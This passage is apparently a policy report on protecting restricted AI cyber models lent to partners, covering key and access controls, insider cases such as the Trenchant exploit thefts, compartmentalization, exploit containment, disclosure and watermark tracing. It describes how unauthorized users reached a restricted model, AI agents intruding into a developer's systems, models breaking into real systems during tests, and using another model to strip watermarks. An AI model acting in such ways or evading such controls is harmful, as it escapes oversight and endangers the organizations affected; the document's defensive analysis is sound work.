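Phishing is a different kind of attack, in which a fake login page tricks someone into typing a password. Phishing-resistant sign-in replaces the password with a secret that never leaves the user's phone, computer or hardware key. At each login, the device signs a fresh challenge tied to the genuine site's address, so a fake site gets nothing it can reuse. Partners need this protection because their staff are obvious targets, and Anthropic will soon require it. But it wouldn't have helped in April, since neither account of what happened mentions anyone being tricked out of a password. It also protects only the login, so malicious software on an employee's computer may still be able to copy the session that follows.

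API keys need their own protection because an ordinary key works for anyone, from anywhere, until someone cancels it. A short-lived key expires automatically, perhaps after an hour. If the key is also bound to a device, each request must be signed with a secret stored on that device, so a copy of the key won't work elsewhere. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic already protects its weights with similar measures, including device authorization and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts.

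Binding the key to the vendor's machines would have stopped the April contractors if they copied it and used it on their own computers, but not if they sent their requests from the vendor's machines. Expiry alone would have helped only until they used the same flaw to get another key. The seven-day limit that Anthropic sets for partners' keys, for example, would have forced them to return to the platform at least once during the two weeks.

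A developer can also keep the key out of reach altogether. In August, after its models broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic asked organizations that test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to store API keys outside the test environment. A separate service can add the key to each outgoing request, so nothing inside the environment can copy it. The same design on a labeling platform might have kept the key from the contractors, unless the flaw also exposed the separate service.

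Separate workspaces limit the damage when a key leaks. The developer puts a restricted model in a workspace with its own members and keys, and keys from other workspaces can't reach it. This would probably have stopped the April group on either account, as long as the contractors' ordinary work didn't involve Mythos. The group's claim that it could use other unreleased models, if true, suggests the vendor's access wasn't divided this way. Anthropic's rule for Red Team Access is stricter, because API keys are turned off in those workspaces.

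Removing people's access promptly when they leave closes accounts that nobody is watching. With single sign-on, disabling one central login cuts off everything attached to it. API keys may still work, because a program can go on using a key long after the employee who created it has left, so someone has to find and cancel them separately. The developer usually can't tell when a partner's employee has left, so it depends on the partner to act. Prompt removal probably wouldn't have prevented the unauthorized access in April. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) describes the contractor as currently employed by a company working with Anthropic.

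Alerts on unusual use can't prevent the first request, but they could have cut the two weeks short. The group avoided hacking tasks and made harmless requests, such as building a simple website, so a filter for dangerous prompts would have had little to catch. But a key issued for labeling work was first used to call the model on the day Anthropic announced it, and an alert could have caught that without anyone reading a prompt. How well a developer can spot a stolen credential from traffic alone depends on what it can see of a partner's use.

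### The Cathedral intrusion

Outside software connected to a company's systems can give intruders another way in. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had used flaws in such software to enter Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), drawing on The Washington Post, said the flaws were in administrative and sales programs. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages.

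Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of information from its IT, sales and human resources systems. It said that customers' conversations with Claude, its source code and its weights were safe. It also said that its monitoring had detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it blocked the access that day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security.

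Neither side said that the agents had reached a restricted model. But an attacker who had read Anthropic's internal messages and meeting transcripts could write a convincing message to the administrator of a partner's account. Phishing-resistant sign-in would have made no difference in April, but it is a good defense against that kind of attack.

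## Insiders at a partner, and what compartmentalization can do about them

Better logins and short-lived keys keep strangers out, but they don't stop an insider, a person with legitimate access who misuses it. The closest precedent for an insider at a partner is Peter Williams, who became general manager of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defense contractor L3Harris. Trenchant finds unknown software flaws, writes exploits for them and sells the exploits only to the US government and its allies. From 2022 to 2025, Williams stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. A US judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

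Trenchant's specialists did by hand much of what a partner can now ask a restricted model to do. A partner allowed to generate exploits ends up with similar files and has to trust its staff not to sell them.

### The Trenchant thefts

Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, and by 2016 he had joined one of the companies that later formed Trenchant. In April 2022 he opened an anonymous email account under the name John Taylor and contacted Operation Zero, a Russian company that buys and resells exploits. Prosecutors said he chose the company because it paid the highest prices, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*.

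He signed a separate contract for each tool. The first was worth about $240,000, a later one $2 million and the last $500,000. Together the contracts promised more than $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he received about $1.3 million. Part of the money depended on the exploits continuing to work, which gave him a reason to update them when software makers released patches. In one case he agreed to at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

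Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million over the same years, including over $775,000 in 2024. His lawyer and family described burnout, depression and money troubles, while prosecutors described a growing taste for luxury. He put $300,000 down on a $1.5 million house in Washington, which might not have looked strange for someone on his salary.

Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an air-gapped network, which had no connection to the internet and so was protected from remote intruders. But Williams worked there and had "super user" access, so he could see all the activity, logs and data on the network. He copied code onto a portable hard drive in the Washington and Sydney offices, moved it to a personal computer, removed anything that pointed to him or the company, and sent it to the buyer in encrypted form.

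There is little public evidence for the usual estimate of Trenchant's loss, $35 million. Williams gave FBI agents that figure as his estimate for just two of the tools, and prosecutors then sought the same amount in restitution. The court ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million on top of the $1.3 million in his plea agreement, Zero Day reported.

Those sums don't measure the harm to anyone attacked with the tools. Operation Zero resold them to at least one unauthorized user, according to the US Treasury statement in MeriTalk's *Treasury sanctions Russian exploit broker Operation Zero*. Williams knew his code was spreading, because he had recognized some of it in use by a South Korean broker, but he still sold at least one more tool.

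Some of Trenchant's work may also have reached criminals. TechCrunch reported that Russian spies and then Chinese cybercriminals had used Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit with 23 components. According to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*, two former L3Harris employees said Trenchant had built at least part of it. Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built ‘Coruna’ iPhone Hacking Toolkit* notes that it is still unclear how Coruna leaked. Nobody can yet attribute the leak to Williams.

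### How the FBI caught him

In October 2024, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams became general manager the same month. He oversaw the trusted company investigator who carried out Trenchant's own inquiry into the leak, according to a court document described in Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025).

The inquiry found no compromise of the secure network, except that a former employee had connected a device to the internet that should have stayed offline. In February 2025, Williams suspended a developer by video call, and the company later fired him. Colleagues told the developer that the company suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits. He denied it, saying he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to Chrome ones.

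Prosecutors said Williams stood by while the developer took the blame for what Williams had done. The court documents didn't address whether Williams directed suspicion at the developer, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*.

The FBI had begun its own investigation. On July 2, 2025, Williams told agents that the easiest way to steal code from the network without setting off an alarm was to download it to a phone or external drive. He had used that method himself, and had delivered the last tool to the Russians only days earlier. At a second interview on August 6, he confessed after the agents showed him records of the cryptocurrency payments, copies of the contracts and evidence of his anonymous email accounts.

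Trenchant's security never exposed the thefts, which went on for three years. The first warning came from outside the company, after the stolen code had reached another broker. The company then investigated, but its investigator reported to the thief.

### Why vetting the organization isn't enough

Trenchant would probably have passed any check a developer makes on a partner. It was a cleared US defense contractor with an air-gapped network and government customers, and prosecutors accused neither Trenchant nor L3Harris of wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*.

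Checks on individuals might not have helped either. Williams had helped certify security products for Australia's classified networks, so he could plausibly have been the security lead Anthropic asks an applicant to name. A duty to report misuse, like the one in OpenAI's contract, might also have failed, because at Trenchant the manager overseeing a report could have been the person it was about.

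Like Trenchant, the Israeli spyware company NSO Group has had an insider case. In 2018, a former employee allegedly stole source code and tried to sell it, as a researcher at the surveillance watchdog Citizen Lab recalled in Insurance Journal (2025).

AI developers have not solved the problem of insiders among their own staff. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, warned that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk, because foreign agents are hard to catch. They also cited Anthropic's acknowledgment in February 2026 that its current security could not defend against sophisticated insiders. Developers can therefore hardly expect a partner such as a bank or a power company to rule out insiders.

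### The odds across a whole program

The formula for stolen accounts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, also gives the chance of at least one insider case in a year, if *p* is each user's yearly chance of seriously misusing the model and *n* is the number of users. With 200 partners, 25 users at each and *p* = 1 in 10,000, *n* is 5,000 and the chance is about 39%. Over three years, roughly as long as Williams's thefts lasted, it rises to about 78%.

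These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* for users of restricted models. The table shows how much the yearly result depends on the inputs.

| Users at each of 200 partners | *p* = 1 in 100,000 | *p* = 1 in 10,000 | *p* = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 25 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 75 | 14% | 78% | almost 100% |

Prosecution rates suggest that *p* is low. Millions of Americans hold security clearances, and prosecutors charge only a handful of them with spying or leaking each year, a rate closer to one in a million. But that rate includes only people who were caught, and most clearance holders have nothing as easy to sell as an exploit. In 2023, Operation Zero publicly offered between $200,000 and $20 million for some mobile phone exploits. An insider's temptation depends partly on the price, so *p* could rise as a model produces more valuable exploits.

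As with stolen accounts, cases of misuse are probably not independent, because one cause can affect many people at once. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody misuses the model, and in the tenth a foreign intelligence service runs a recruiting campaign that raises each user's chance of misusing it to 1 in 1,000. The average chance per year is still 1 in 10,000. But with 5,000 users, the chance of at least one case in a random year is about 10%, compared with 39% if cases were independent, and in the bad year there are five cases on average.

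The formula may also count too few people. Only a partner's 25 approved users can send requests to the model, but system administrators, backup operators and outside contractors may be able to open the stored results without an account with the developer.

### How governments divide secrets

Governments have long assumed that some trusted people will turn out to be untrustworthy. Compartmentalization limits the damage by giving each person access only to the secrets their task requires. If a partner splits its findings evenly among ten separate teams, one disloyal team member can take about a tenth of them. The chance that someone is disloyal stays the same unless the partner also cuts the number of users.

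In the US, a person must normally have both a security clearance and a need to know to see classified information. A clearance is a judgment that the person can be trusted with secrets at a certain level. For need to know, a 1995 executive order requires someone who already holds a particular piece of information to determine that the recipient needs it for an authorized government task.

For especially sensitive work, an agency can set up a special access program, which has stricter rules than the classification level alone requires. Officials keep a list of everyone they have "read in", meaning briefed on the program and its rules. A top secret clearance alone isn't enough to get on the list, and officials read people out when their work on the program ends.

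Other rules govern where people work and what they can do alone. Staff handle the most sensitive intelligence in secure rooms, usually without their phones. Under a two-person rule, nobody may be alone with certain items, such as nuclear weapons or some cryptographic keys. Each person must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

Under originator control, the recipient of a shared document must ask the agency that produced it before passing it on. If classified material ends up on a system that isn't approved for it, staff isolate the system, report the spill, trace the copies and assess the damage.

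Few of these rules automatically cover a private company's exploits. Williams's lawyer argued that the stolen tools were unclassified commercial products that Trenchant could sell without government permission. Prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets. A partner's findings will often be unclassified trade secrets too, so any compartments have to come from its contract with the developer or its own policy.

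### Where the rules failed

The most common failure was to let people who ran a system read everything on it. Jack Teixeira, a junior computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had access to a top secret network because he helped maintain it. He posted military secrets on Discord from around February 2022 until early 2023, first as written summaries and later as photographs of documents. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), specialists like him needed access to the system but not to the intelligence on it.

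Many of his colleagues believed that a clearance and a login entitled them to read anything they could find. The unit added to the confusion by encouraging its computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The network didn't enforce the need-to-know rule, so the rule depended on people applying it.

Edward Snowden, who leaked National Security Agency (NSA) files in 2013, had worked as a system administrator. A 2016 House Intelligence Committee review concluded that he took about 1.5 million documents and used his administrator access to search colleagues' drives. Snowden disputes much of that review, but his job gave him far wider access than an ordinary analyst had.

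In 2016 an employee of the CIA's hacking unit stole a large part of its hacking tools and documents, which WikiLeaks published the next year under the name Vault 7. A CIA task force found that most of the sensitive cyber weapons were "not compartmented", according to The Washington Times (2020). Staff shared administrator passwords, the unit had no effective controls on removable drives, and users could open old data indefinitely.

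The CIA also couldn't tell how much data it had lost. Because the network had no user activity monitoring, the task force could only estimate that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, according to excerpts of its report released by Senator Ron Wyden. *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from the senator's office, quotes the task force's admission that the CIA might never have noticed the loss if the thief had secretly given the data to a foreign government.

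The CIA had been warned by earlier breaches at other agencies. The Washington Examiner's *Fixation on cyber weapons left CIA hackers vulnerable to leaks* reported that the task force conceded the CIA had been too slow to add safeguards it knew it needed. A company under pressure to fix thousands of flaws could easily put the work ahead of security too.

People can also notice an insider and fail to act. Teixeira's colleagues saw suspicious behavior at least four times. After one of them caught him writing a note from intelligence material, his superiors told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what it said or whether he shredded it. His superiors also twice ordered him to stop looking at material he didn't need, but he continued.

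Three people knew they had a duty to tell security officials but chose not to give them the full story. Some in the unit feared that the officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that a proper report could have shortened the leak by several months. The leaker's background check had also turned up negative information, but investigators didn't pass the details to his unit. The Air Force later disciplined 15 people, according to Defense One (2023).

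Two-person rules address the problem more directly because they don't depend on someone reporting a colleague. On Teixeira's night shift, people could spend hours alone in parts of the facility and print large numbers of documents without anyone noticing. Requiring a second person to release each print job would have made that harder. At Trenchant, a similar rule for copying code onto a drive would have forced Williams to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague.

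Such rules are hard to apply. After Snowden's leaks, NSA director Keith Alexander told Congress that the agency would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators. Three years later, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or fully installed the technology to oversee them. An administrator may perform hundreds of routine actions a day, and a colleague who must approve all of them will soon approve them without reading them.

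A second approver also adds less protection than multiplying the odds of disloyalty would suggest. If each of two people has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being disloyal, the chance that both are is 1 in 100 million, but a disloyal employee only needs a busy colleague who will approve a plausible request. The approver may also work for the person asking, and few of Trenchant's employees would have found it easy to refuse the general manager.

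There is some evidence that compartments work. Trenchant had separate teams for different kinds of exploits, according to a TechCrunch report that Lawfare cited. If the fired developer's account is true, that separation kept him away from the Chrome exploits, though it didn't limit Williams. The CIA thief apparently didn't get the contents of a more sensitive "Gold folder", according to IOL's *CIA unit that developed hacking tools failed to secure own systems*. Successes like these rarely become public, because a person who can't reach a secret leaves little to investigate, so the known cases are much better evidence of how compartments fail than of how often they succeed.

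### When compartments block useful sharing

Dividing information can also keep it from people who need it. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA had learned in early 2000 that one future hijacker held a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. The agency didn't put either man on a watchlist until August 2001. Late that month, an FBI analyst misunderstood the rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations and kept a criminal investigator from joining the search for one of them.

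The commission criticized excessive classification and compartmentalization and wanted to replace "need to know" with "need to share". It said officials risked punishment for sharing too much but gained little by sharing well. A partner's employees may face the same incentives. They could lose their jobs for leaking an exploit, but if they fail to warn another company about a flaw, they may never hear about the attack that follows. Glasswing's partners faced this problem until May, when Anthropic agreed to let them share information about threats.

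But wider sharing puts more information within reach of someone like Teixeira. The commission proposed controlling access to the data rather than to the whole network. An agency would write each report in a form it could share widely and keep the sensitive details about sources separate. A reader who needed those details could request them, and the system would record the request.

The same division works for software flaws. Most people who have to respond to a flaw need to know which product it affects, how serious it is and how to protect themselves, but far fewer need working attack code. A partner can therefore share warnings and patches widely while keeping exploits within a small group.

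### Compartments inside a partner's program

Suppose the bank from the earlier example is testing its payment software. It can give five engineers six weeks of access for that project alone. Their workspace contains the payment code and the findings about it, but nothing from the bank's other projects. The membership list works like a read-in list, and an administrator removes everyone when the project ends. An engineer who changes projects loses access to the old one.

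Both developers' access settings support this, but the bank still has to divide its own storage the same way. If all the reports end up in one shared folder, the separate workspaces will achieve little.

The administrators need limits too, given what happened at the NSA, the Air National Guard and Trenchant. The person who maintains the storage system can keep it running without being able to read the files, if the bank encrypts them and gives someone else the keys. Senior managers need to know how many serious flaws remain open and what it will cost to fix them, but they don't need the code that exploits them.

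The bank can then give findings and exploits to different people. The engineers who repair the software get a description of each flaw and a test to check the repair. A smaller team holds the exploits and uses them to confirm that flaws are real. Anthropic's tiers make this easier, since the repair team could work with Defense Access while only the exploit team has Red Team Access.

This separation slows an insider down but may not stop one. A skilled engineer can sometimes write an exploit from a good description of the flaw, or ask another model to write it. Either route takes extra work and risks leaving evidence, whereas Williams could copy finished tools.

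Generating an exploit should require two approvals. The engineer names the target, shows that its owner has authorized the test and explains why a working exploit is necessary. An approver from the project checks the technical need, and another from outside the project and its chain of command checks the authorization. Software should unlock the request only after both approve, because an engineer can ignore a written policy as easily as Teixeira ignored need to know. Delaney and colleagues included multi-party authorization among the safeguards that developers should report for their own staff, and it suits partners for the same reasons.

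Requiring two approvals would stop an employee from quietly using the model to create an exploit for sale, but not from stealing one the bank had already made. Copying an exploit out of storage therefore needs a second approval too. A hidden mark in each copy could help identify the thief afterward, although Williams removed identifying details from his copies.

Having two people approve each request takes staff time and delays work. If ten engineers each make five requests a day, and each approver spends ten minutes on a request, each approver has more than eight hours of reviewing a day. The bank therefore needs two people who do almost nothing else. The delay may be a bigger problem than the workload, because an agent that could test flaws all night will stop at its first exploit request and wait until the approvers arrive in the morning.

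That delay slows the checking and patching of flaws, which Anthropic has identified as the bottleneck. The bank can reduce the delay by requiring two approvals only for complete working exploits, because a harmless crash is often enough to prove that a flaw exists. The approvers could also authorize work on a named target for a week at a time, but an insider could then misuse the permission until it expired.

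During an attack, even an hour may be too long to wait. The bank could let one person approve an emergency request, as long as the system immediately alerts someone outside the team and two people review the request the next day. Frequent emergency requests would themselves be a warning sign.

The bank also needs a plan for when an exploit goes missing. The CIA's hacking unit had failed to prepare for limiting the damage if its tools became public. Trenchant had a commercial reason not to have the flaws its products exploited fixed, since a patch could make those products worthless. A bank that uses a model for defense has no such conflict. It can warn the software's maker at once, and a quick patch will make the stolen exploit much less useful. Until the flaw is patched, the bank can isolate the systems most exposed to it.

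Whoever investigates the loss should have had no access to the missing exploit and shouldn't report to anyone who did. At a large partner, this could be the internal audit department or an outside firm reporting to the board. The developer could write that requirement into the contract and ask to receive the result directly. This would be a small burden in normal times, and at Trenchant it would have kept Williams away from the inquiry.

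A small company can't separate so many roles. If a testing firm has only two certified testers, they might approve each other's requests and investigate each other's mistakes. The developer could supply the second approver, but that would slow the work and show the developer more of the clients' affairs. Alternatively, the developer could let the firm use the model to search for flaws and write patches, but not to generate exploits.

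## Keeping exploits and other outputs from leaving

Compartments limit how many people can reach an exploit, but a leaked copy still works after the developer closes the partner's account, because an exploit doesn't need the model to run.

Exploits are also small. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the model wrote for FreeBSD, an operating system for servers, with a core of roughly 1,000 bytes, about as much text as a long paragraph. A cap on outgoing data can slow the theft of a model's weights, which fill very large files, but no practical cap would stop a file that small. An insider could carry an exploit out on a drive, as Peter Williams did at Trenchant, or photograph it on a screen.

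### Which outputs are most dangerous

Outputs are more dangerous when they leave an attacker less work to do. The table lists them from least to most dangerous, except for the patch, whose danger depends on who has installed it.

| Output | What an attacker still has to do | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| General description: the product and the severity | Find the flaw | Anyone deciding how urgently to act |
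| Precise report: where the flaw is and what causes it | Work out how to exploit it | The software's maintainer |
| Proof of concept: code that triggers the flaw, often just a crash | Turn the crash into control of the machine | Engineers checking that the flaw is real |
| Reliable exploit | Choose a target | A few testers, for a short time |
| Patch | Compare the old and new code, find the flaw and write an exploit | Every user of the software |

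Strong models are narrowing the gap between these levels. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times on the same test. Carlini and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. It picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on those succeeded. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was more worried about this skill at building complete attacks than about the skill at finding flaws.

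A precise report of a flaw is therefore nearly as dangerous as an exploit if the person who has it also has a comparable model, and much less dangerous otherwise. Some flaws are hard to exploit even with such a model. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had been unable to exploit any of them because the kernel has other layers of defense.

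A patch protects the people who install it, but anyone can also study it to learn how to exploit the flaw. Carlini and colleagues called it "a roadmap to the bug". Suppose 10,000 machines run a flawed program, and half of the remaining unpatched machines get the patch every 30 days. An exploit then works on 10,000 machines on the day the patch comes out, 5,000 after 30 days, 2,500 after 60 and 1,250 after 90. Meanwhile, more attackers learn to write the exploit, so the total danger may rise for some days or weeks before it falls. A leaked exploit matters most before the patch exists, when users can't protect themselves by updating. It adds much less once attackers have had time to write their own.

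For most of the flaws that Anthropic's models have found, that decline hasn't begun. Anthropic (2026) tracks its findings in open-source software on a public dashboard. By November 2, 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 629, or about 12%. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 of these, partly because checking and reporting take a lot of work. Some of the rest duplicate flaws that others had already reported.

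Flaws in a cryptographic algorithm can take longer to fix, because every product that uses the algorithm has to switch to another. Claude found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method, but HAWK was still a candidate standard, so there was little to replace. Anthropic told HAWK's designers, the US standards agency NIST and industry partners before publishing the attack, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*.

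If a model gives someone usable instructions for causing an outbreak, no patch can make them harmless. Vaccines and treatments may reduce the harm, but they take far longer to develop and deliver than a software patch, and for some diseases they may never arrive. A life sciences program therefore has to rely more on the model refusing to write dangerous outputs. If the model does write one, the partner can never safely publish the details and has to protect the output for as long as a copy exists.

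### Making fewer exploits and sealing them in

A partner can't leak an exploit it never generated, so by default its engineers should ask the model for a description of the flaw and a harmless test. For memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside its own memory, a crash under a checking tool usually proves the flaw is real. Anthropic reported 112 flaws of this kind that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all of them were real. Logic flaws, such as a login check that an attacker can skip, don't cause a crash, so an engineer may have to demonstrate the bypass to show that it exists.

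Sometimes only an exploit reveals how serious a flaw is. Judging from the source code, a standard defense seemed likely to block any attack on a flaw in FreeBSD. Carlini and colleagues learned only from the model's attempt to get past this defense that it didn't cover the code containing the flaw. A partner that strictly banned exploits might have underestimated the flaw and patched it late.

When an exploit is necessary, the partner can keep it in a sealed test environment, a temporary machine that holds a copy of the target software and has no route to the internet or the company's network. Anthropic ran its own searches in this kind of isolated container. The agent writes the exploit and runs it against the copy. A small program then sends out a short result in a fixed format: whether the attack worked, which versions it affects and how severe it is. After engineers test the patch against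 the exploit, the partner destroys the whole environment.

The environment is harder to seal when the model is hosted, because it needs a connection to the host's servers. The exploit's text travels over that connection to the sealed machine. The partner can restrict the connection to a single address, but copies of the exploit may remain in the developer's logs and in the agent's transcript. An engineer who can read the transcript can copy the exploit by hand, so the transcript needs the same protection as the exploit.

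Deleting exploits on a schedule limits how many a thief can take at once. A partner that generates 20 exploits a week and deletes each one after four weeks holds about 80 at any time, compared with about 1,040 if it keeps them for a year. Little is lost by deleting them, because the model can usually write a new exploit from the report if somebody needs one. Engineers need the exploit until they have confirmed the fix, so the countdown to deletion should start when the patch passes its tests. Backups and transcripts have to follow the same schedule, because a thief could also take exploits from them.

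Data-loss filters scan outgoing email, uploads and file copies for material that should stay inside. A partner can put a distinctive marker in every exploit file and have the filter block anything that contains it. This works well against accidents, such as an engineer attaching the wrong file, but a thief can encrypt the file or delete the marker. False alarms also limit how strict a filter can be. If staff send a million messages a month and the filter wrongly stops one in a thousand, the security team has to review about 1,000 innocent messages to find perhaps one leak.

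### Reporting a flaw without exposing it

Some outputs have to leave, because a maintainer can't fix a flaw without the details. The sender can encrypt the report with the maintainer's public key, so that only the maintainer's private key can decrypt it. An intruder who breaks into the mail server then can't read the report. Encryption doesn't help if the intruder has access to the maintainer's computer, and it can't stop the maintainer from passing the report on.

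Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* mainly sets deadlines for disclosure and has no rule on encryption. For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to share details publicly after 30 days if the flaw is of critical or high severity and after 45 days otherwise, or when a patch comes out, if that is sooner. For flaws reported before that date, the limit is 90 days. After a patch, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

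Shorter deadlines reduce how long a secret stays in storage and put pressure on slow maintainers. But Anthropic's own figures suggest that many flaws will still be unpatched at the deadline, even allowing for how recent some of its reports were in November. If Anthropic keeps to 30 days, it will sometimes publish details that help attackers before a fix exists. It can grant a 14-day extension to a maintainer who is making progress and adjust deadlines in unusual cases.

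These rules apply only to flaws that Anthropic discovers. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is also limited to the company's own discoveries, so neither covers a partner's findings.

While a flaw is secret, Anthropic publishes a hash of the report as proof of the finding. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing one letter produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file. When Anthropic later publishes the report, anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the earlier string. An attacker who guessed the exact text could confirm the guess in the same way, so a very short report needs random characters added before hashing.

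Anthropic's public ledger had 7,349 hashes on November 2. An entry shows only the hash and a date until Anthropic notifies the maintainer, after which it also shows the flaw's severity. The project's name and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure period ends.

The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic takes them from its own records and notes that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider can be sure only that the report existed by the time its hash appeared online.

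A hash also does not guarantee that the details will follow on time. Nearly three weeks after the dashboard's launch, the security company VulnCheck counted 10 findings past their 90-day deadline that Anthropic still had not revealed. The ledger at least allowed an outsider to notice the missed deadlines.

### Tracing a leak to a partner

To trace an exploit that leaks anyway, the developer could hide a different watermark in each partner's outputs. In a program, the watermark can consist of choices that don't affect what the code does, such as the style of variable names or whether a comparison reads "a < b" or "b > a". A choice between two forms stores one bit, so eight such choices give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, enough to tell 200 partners apart. Thirteen would be enough for 5,000 individual users.

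An eight-bit mark can identify the source of a leak only if the partners don't compare copies. If the developer gives each partner the same tool with a different mark, three partners who compare copies can see every place where their copies differ. They can then combine the versions into one whose mark matches none of theirs and may match an innocent partner's.

Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, showed how to catch at least one such colluder with high probability. His original code needs about

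100 · *c*² · ⌈ln(1/*ε*)⌉ bits.

Here *c* is the largest number of colluders the code must withstand, *ε* is the chance of falsely accusing a given innocent partner, ln is the natural logarithm, and the brackets mean rounding up. For three colluders and a one-in-a-million chance, ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8, which rounds up to 14, so the code needs 100 × 9 × 14 = 12,600 bits. With 200 partners, the chance of accusing at least one innocent partner is up to about 1 in 5,000. Keeping that chance to one in a million requires an *ε* of 1 in 200 million, which lengthens the code to 18,000 bits.

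For each position in the mark, the developer secretly picks a probability *p*, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each partner a 1 with that probability, so one of the two bit values is rare at most positions. After a leak, the developer scores every partner by comparing their mark with the leaked copy. Laarhoven and de Weger (2011), in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, analyzed a version in which a match on a rare bit earns many points, a match on a common bit earns few, and a mismatch loses points.

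For example, if *p* is 0.1 and the leaked copy has a 1, a partner with a 1 gains 3 points and a partner with a 0 loses a third of a point. An innocent partner has a 1 only a tenth of the time, so its average score per position is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0. Over thousands of positions, innocent partners' scores stay near zero. The leaked bits came from the colluders, so at least one of them very probably builds up a high score. The developer accuses anyone whose score is above a set threshold.

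Tracing a leak to a larger group of colluders requires a much longer code because each member contributes a smaller share of the leaked copy. In a group of *c* colluders, each member's expected score is proportional to the code's length divided by *c*, while the random variation in an innocent partner's score grows with the square root of the length. The length therefore has to grow with *c*² to distinguish colluders from innocent partners.

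Later work reduced the constant of 100. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, shortened the code by a factor of about four. Laarhoven and de Weger proved that a constant of 23.79 is enough for any group of two or more colluders, which gives about 2,960 bits in the three-colluder example, with an equally small chance of missing all three. For large groups, their constant falls to about 4.93. According to *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013), no code can have a constant below 2 for large groups. If that limit also held for three colluders, the code would need at least about 250 bits.

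A short program can't carry even 2,960 bits. Choi, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, counted the places in Python programs where they could hide bits in variable names and eight kinds of interchangeable code. Programs of about 42 lines had room for 35 bits on average, and those of about 463 lines had room for 202. At those rates, hiding 2,960 bits would take roughly 3,500 to 6,800 lines, and hiding Tardos's original 12,600 would take 15,000 to 29,000.

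Predictable text can carry less of a watermark. In *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied watermarks that leave the model's usual choice of words statistically unchanged. They proved that identifying one of *N* users takes about ln(*N*)/*h* tokens (word fragments), where *h* measures how unpredictable each token is. Limiting false accusations adds to the length. Keeping the chance of accusing each innocent user to one in a million takes about 13.8/*h* tokens, which is 138 if *h* is 0.1 and 1,380 if it is 0.01. Code often has a low *h* because the rules of the programming language determine much of it. Some texts are therefore long enough to show that a model wrote them but too short to identify the user.

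Collusion, in which partners compare their copies to find the identifying marks, may be a smaller problem for exploits than for films or documents. If two partners ask a model about the same flaw, it writes a separate program for each, so comparing the programs reveals little about where the marks are. The long codes designed to resist collusion suit material that the developer sends to many partners at once, such as an advance warning about a flaw.

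Even then, the calculation assumes that colluders can change only the places where their copies differ. But a programmer can rename every variable, including those that are identical in every copy. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) uses a version of Tardos's code that still works after an attacker erases some, but not all, of the bits.

### What rewriting does to a mark

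A lone thief can ask another model to rewrite the exploit to remove its watermark, and tests from 2026 suggest that this usually works. *SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) hid watermarks in code while a model was writing it. *RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) added them afterward, as did Choi and colleagues. Random guessing recovers 50% of a watermark's bits.

| Test | Size of mark | Unchanged code | Altered code |
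|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 8 bits | 80–89% of bits recovered, depending on the model | 64% of bits after random edits, on one model |
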